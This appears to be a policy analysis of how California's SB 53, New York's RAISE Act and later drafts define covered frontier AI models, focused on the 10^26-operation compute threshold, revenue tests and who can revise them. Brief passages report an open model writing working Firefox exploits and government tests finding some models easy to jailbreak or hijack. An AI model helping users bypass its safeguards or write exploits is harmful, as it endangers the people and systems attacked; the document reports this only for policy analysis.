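The text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the rule on later training and the $500 million revenue test. It drops the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause. Law firm summaries can mislead on these points. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a revenue test replacing a "compute-based" definition, but the 10^26 threshold remains, and a company with high revenue but no frontier model has no duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI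 Models* defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, but the statute also includes a person who has started to train one.

The argument for copying California's definitions is mainly practical. The leading developers offer the same models in both states, and common definitions let them use one calculation to determine whether both laws cover them. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the cost of compliance. California's tests are also easier to apply. A company knows last year's revenue, whereas the original RAISE Act required it to estimate average cloud prices and, for a distilled model, to find out how someone else had trained the larger model.

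Supporters of the original RAISE Act can fairly say that the amendments weakened it. Under the original, a lab that spent $150 million training a model but earned little had the full duties, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, it has the lighter duties and, as in California, is exempt from the main fines, which apply only to large frontier developers. The original also covered any AI model above its thresholds, while the amended act covers only foundation models. It therefore probably excludes a very large model built solely to design proteins, which the original would have covered.

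Losing the distillation clause has a limited effect because so few independent distillers would have met the spending test. The amendment expanded coverage in other ways. Developers now have to include later training in a model's compute total, and without the cost test, the amount of compute needed for a model to be covered no longer rises as chips get cheaper. However, the amendment also removed strict duties for well-funded labs with low revenue.

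### Five cases

The table applies the three texts to five developers. "Full duties" are those of a large developer or large frontier developer, and "lighter duties" are those of other frontier developers.

| Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up lightly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model | Probably none; **unclear** whether the original run could count against it | None, because it has not spent $100 million | Same as SB 53 |
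| A small company spends $6 million distilling a frontier model | None; **unclear** whether compute for generating the training data counts | None, although the product is a frontier model | Same as SB 53 |
| A lab trains a foundation model above 10^26 and has $200 million in revenue | Lighter duties | Full duties if the compute cost more than $100 million, otherwise none | Lighter duties |
| A rich company's largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations | None, until later training takes the total above 10^26 | None; **unclear** whether later training counts | Same as SB 53 |
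| A university trains a foundation model above 10^26 for research | Lighter or full duties, depending on revenue; **unclear** for public universities | None | None if the university is in New York; otherwise similar to SB 53 |

Under the original RAISE Act, as under SB 1047, the duties of the lab with $200 million in revenue would have depended on the hourly price of chips. With the same illustrative chip, a lab just above 10^26 operations would have had full duties at $2 per chip-hour and none at $1. The price makes no difference under the two current laws.

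None of the three texts would cover a company that trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the company had $100 billion in revenue and the model outperformed every rival. The exception is a company that distilled the model from its own frontier model while the original RAISE Act applied.

SB 53's definitions contain no academic exemption, and many large universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, hospitals and research grants. If that income counts as "gross revenues", a university that trained a frontier model would be in the upper tier. The definitions also leave unclear whether a public university is a "person". The RAISE Act originally exempted any accredited university doing academic research. The amended version exempts only those in New York State, so a Californian university whose frontier model operates in New York could have duties there that a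 New York university with an identical model would not.

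## Whether the number picks out the right models, and who can change it

Through all their revisions, the three bills kept the figure of 10^26 operations. The argument for choosing models by their training compute has three premises:

1. Training a model with more compute makes it more capable.
2. A more capable model can do more harm.
3. Developers can know a model's training compute earlier, and with less trouble, than its capabilities or risks.

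Heim and Koessler defended a cautious version of this argument in 2024. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against it that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. No model was then publicly known to exceed 10^26 operations, so neither side could test its view on one. Developers have since trained models above and below that threshold.

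### Counting the models above 10^26

Few companies publish their training compute, so outside counts rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has a list of 33 models above 10^25 operations that runs to mid-2025. Only two have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Opus figure speculative and thinks the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Several models on the list, including OpenAI's o3, have no figure. A later Epoch overview lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

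Epoch calculates a model's training compute directly when the developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the training run. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24.

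An error of that size can easily move a model across the threshold. The method also assumes that compute and capability are correlated, so its estimates can't be used as evidence that they are.

Published accounts of SB 53 disagree about whether any model meets its compute threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) states that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

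Brookings is wrong about this. Grok 3, which is above the 10^26 threshold, came out seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and even GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold compute. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as already covered, but a company is covered only if it has at least started training a model above 10^26. Singer and Phillips-Robins are right about xAI, but their OpenAI example is less certain. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, though the model would be above it if the true figure were 2.2 times higher.

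The number of models above the threshold should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the largest training run each year from spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys and the length of the run. It assumes other models will be spread out below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. It then counts how many would exceed a given threshold.

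| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls once developers finish the clusters under construction | about 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. This forecast and Epoch's both date from spring 2025. Epoch counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, and treats all versions built on the same original training run as one model. SB 53 could apply separately to several of those versions.

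Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. The revenue test partly addresses this objection, since the heaviest duties fall on a much smaller number of companies. But most of the models above the threshold will be far from the frontier. In Epoch's middle scenario, only 11 of the models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

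### Does more compute mean more capability?

Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. But the methods keep improving. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability. Over the 38 months from Biden's executive order to December 2026, that gives:

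2^(38/16) ≈ 5.2, and 10^26 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

At that rate, a developer could now match an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about a fifth of the compute, well below the threshold. The rate is a rough average, and progress on particular tasks may be much faster or slower.

Recent evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. But Anthropic says that some of the models that stayed within 10^26 had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

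SB 53 has an odd gap. If Anthropic has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer, but its duties apply only to its frontier models. It could release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without the report the law requires for frontier models, even if that model outperformed every rival. The bill's July 2025 amendments would have largely closed this gap.

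DeepSeek had shown the same problem from outside the leading American companies. It disclosed that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the standard formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. Other mixture-of-experts models are likely to fall below the threshold too. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need 333 trillion training tokens to reach it, about nine times as many as Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion. Many of the best freely downloadable models have this design, so a developer could release a very capable one without coming near the threshold.

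More compute can also add surprisingly little capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Still, Grok 4 was one of the leading models of its time, so a law aimed at frontier models should cover it. Leaving out models below the threshold that the law should cover is a more serious problem.

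The threshold measures training compute, so it also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. "Reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which can help them solve harder problems. Each token takes a given model roughly the same number of operations, so writing 20,000 tokens takes about 40 times as much computation as writing 500.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that ever larger initial training runs are the main source of new capabilities, and that recent developments have undermined this assumption. California has partly addressed this criticism by counting the computation used in reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. It could hardly count the computation used to answer users, because that depends on what they ask and how much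 they are willing to pay, and a developer knows neither before training.

### Does more capability mean more risk?

A more capable model can do more kinds of harm. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and wrote working attacks on those flaws. A much weaker model could not have done this. The announcement doesn't include whether GLM 5.3 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the test does not show that the compute threshold missed a dangerous model.

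But risk also depends on safeguards. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking and to "jailbreaking", where a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. A model that helps with dangerous requests may be more dangerous than a somewhat more capable one that reliably refuses them. Still, a model can't pass on dangerous knowledge it doesn't have, however easily a user gets around its rules. The tests show that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but they don't show that its models could cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

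Specialised models are a clearer problem for compute thresholds. A protein-design model could pose a biological risk even if it was trained with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model, but neither California nor New York has copied the lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained on biological data.

### Can anyone measure it early?

The claim that compute is easy to measure early holds up best, at least when the developer is measuring it. Outsiders find it harder. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a regulator could not use them to determine whether a model near the threshold was above it. California would need the company's own records.

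A developer that knows its compute in advance can also plan to stay below the threshold, and Brookings reports that some observers worry companies will do this to avoid SB 53. The developer could lose little capability if it spent more on better data or let the model reason for longer when it answers. A test of dangerous capabilities would be harder to avoid, but its results would come later than a compute estimate.

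### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept these objections but think critics expect too much of the threshold. In comments on the draft of the California report, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, conceded that nothing changes suddenly when a model passes a "talismanic number". But it argued that governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in every other field of policy, and that thresholds help keep a rule narrow. It also agreed that lawmakers would have to update the thresholds as hardware and training methods improved.

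This is a good defence against the charge that thresholds cover harmless models, because a second test can exempt some of them. Heim and Koessler had in mind a test of capability or risk, while California and New York use revenue. But a second test applied only to models above the threshold can't bring in a dangerous model below it. To cover that model, a law needs another mechanism, such as the European Commission's power to designate models on the basis of their capabilities.

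Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose of these laws better than an operation count, but it would also bring back the problem of predicting performance that SB 1047's early drafts had.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. A company would know in advance that it was covered, and its duties could extend to all its advanced models, however efficiently it trained them. This would cover the Anthropic models that fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and lawmakers would still need a test for which companies to cover.

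### Who can change the number

If efficiency keeps improving, someone has to revise the threshold. The laws and drafts give that power to different bodies.

| Law or draft | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027, but it could not change the $100 million cost test |
| Early drafts of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, by regulation |
| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
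| RAISE Act as amended | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects |

The final version of SB 53 gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the department may offer the legislature guidance on redefining which companies the law covers. The department's first annual report is due by 1 January 2027. New York's statute also contains the 10^26 figure, and a state agency cannot use its general rulemaking power to replace a number that the legislature has fixed.

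Leaving the decision to legislators gives companies more certainty, but legislation is slow. If California's legislature acts on the department's advice in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At the Reason Foundation's rate, training efficiency would improve by about 70 percent during 2027. The foundation, which generally likes SB 53's narrow scope, expects the law to need repeated updates.

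The European Commission can act faster. Maldonado notes that the AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold. The Commission could lower the number to keep covering the same capabilities, or raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models.

California still has to decide which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

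### 10^26 or 10^25 in late 2026

Other American lawmakers have mostly followed California. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold, according to Maldonado, as does the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as the states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges Congress to base a national law on the three states' laws, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

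A rival federal draft, written by Anthropic and obtained by Politico in October 2026, would set the compute threshold at 10^25. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. If they found a risk of catastrophe, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a model's release. These duties go well beyond SB 53's reports, so a company would have more to lose by falling within the definition.

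David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower figure, predicting in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the training compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

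Sacks is right that many small companies could train a model with 10^25 operations, which cost only about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as above 10^26. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties at either threshold.

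His comparison with the leading models is less persuasive. A model trained with a hundredth of the largest model's compute may still be dangerous, and Anthropic's own figures show that a developer can advance the frontier with no more than 10^26 operations. Those figures also make it hard to accuse Anthropic of keeping its models small to escape regulation, since its draft would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company may still gain if the rules burden smaller rivals more, as Sacks suggests.

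The right threshold depends on whether the law should follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger. If leading models use about 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^26 covers models trained with at least a tenth as much compute, but it will have to rise as training runs grow if it is to follow the frontier. A law meant to cover the capabilities that a 10^26 model would have had in 2023 should now set the threshold at about 1.9 × 10^25, much nearer to Anthropic's proposal, and keep lowering it. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by fixed casualty and dollar figures, which favours the lower threshold. But the law would then cover more developers every year, including many whose models were no longer unusual.

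Congress could also influence California's threshold. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure, but the state legislature would still have to vote for it.
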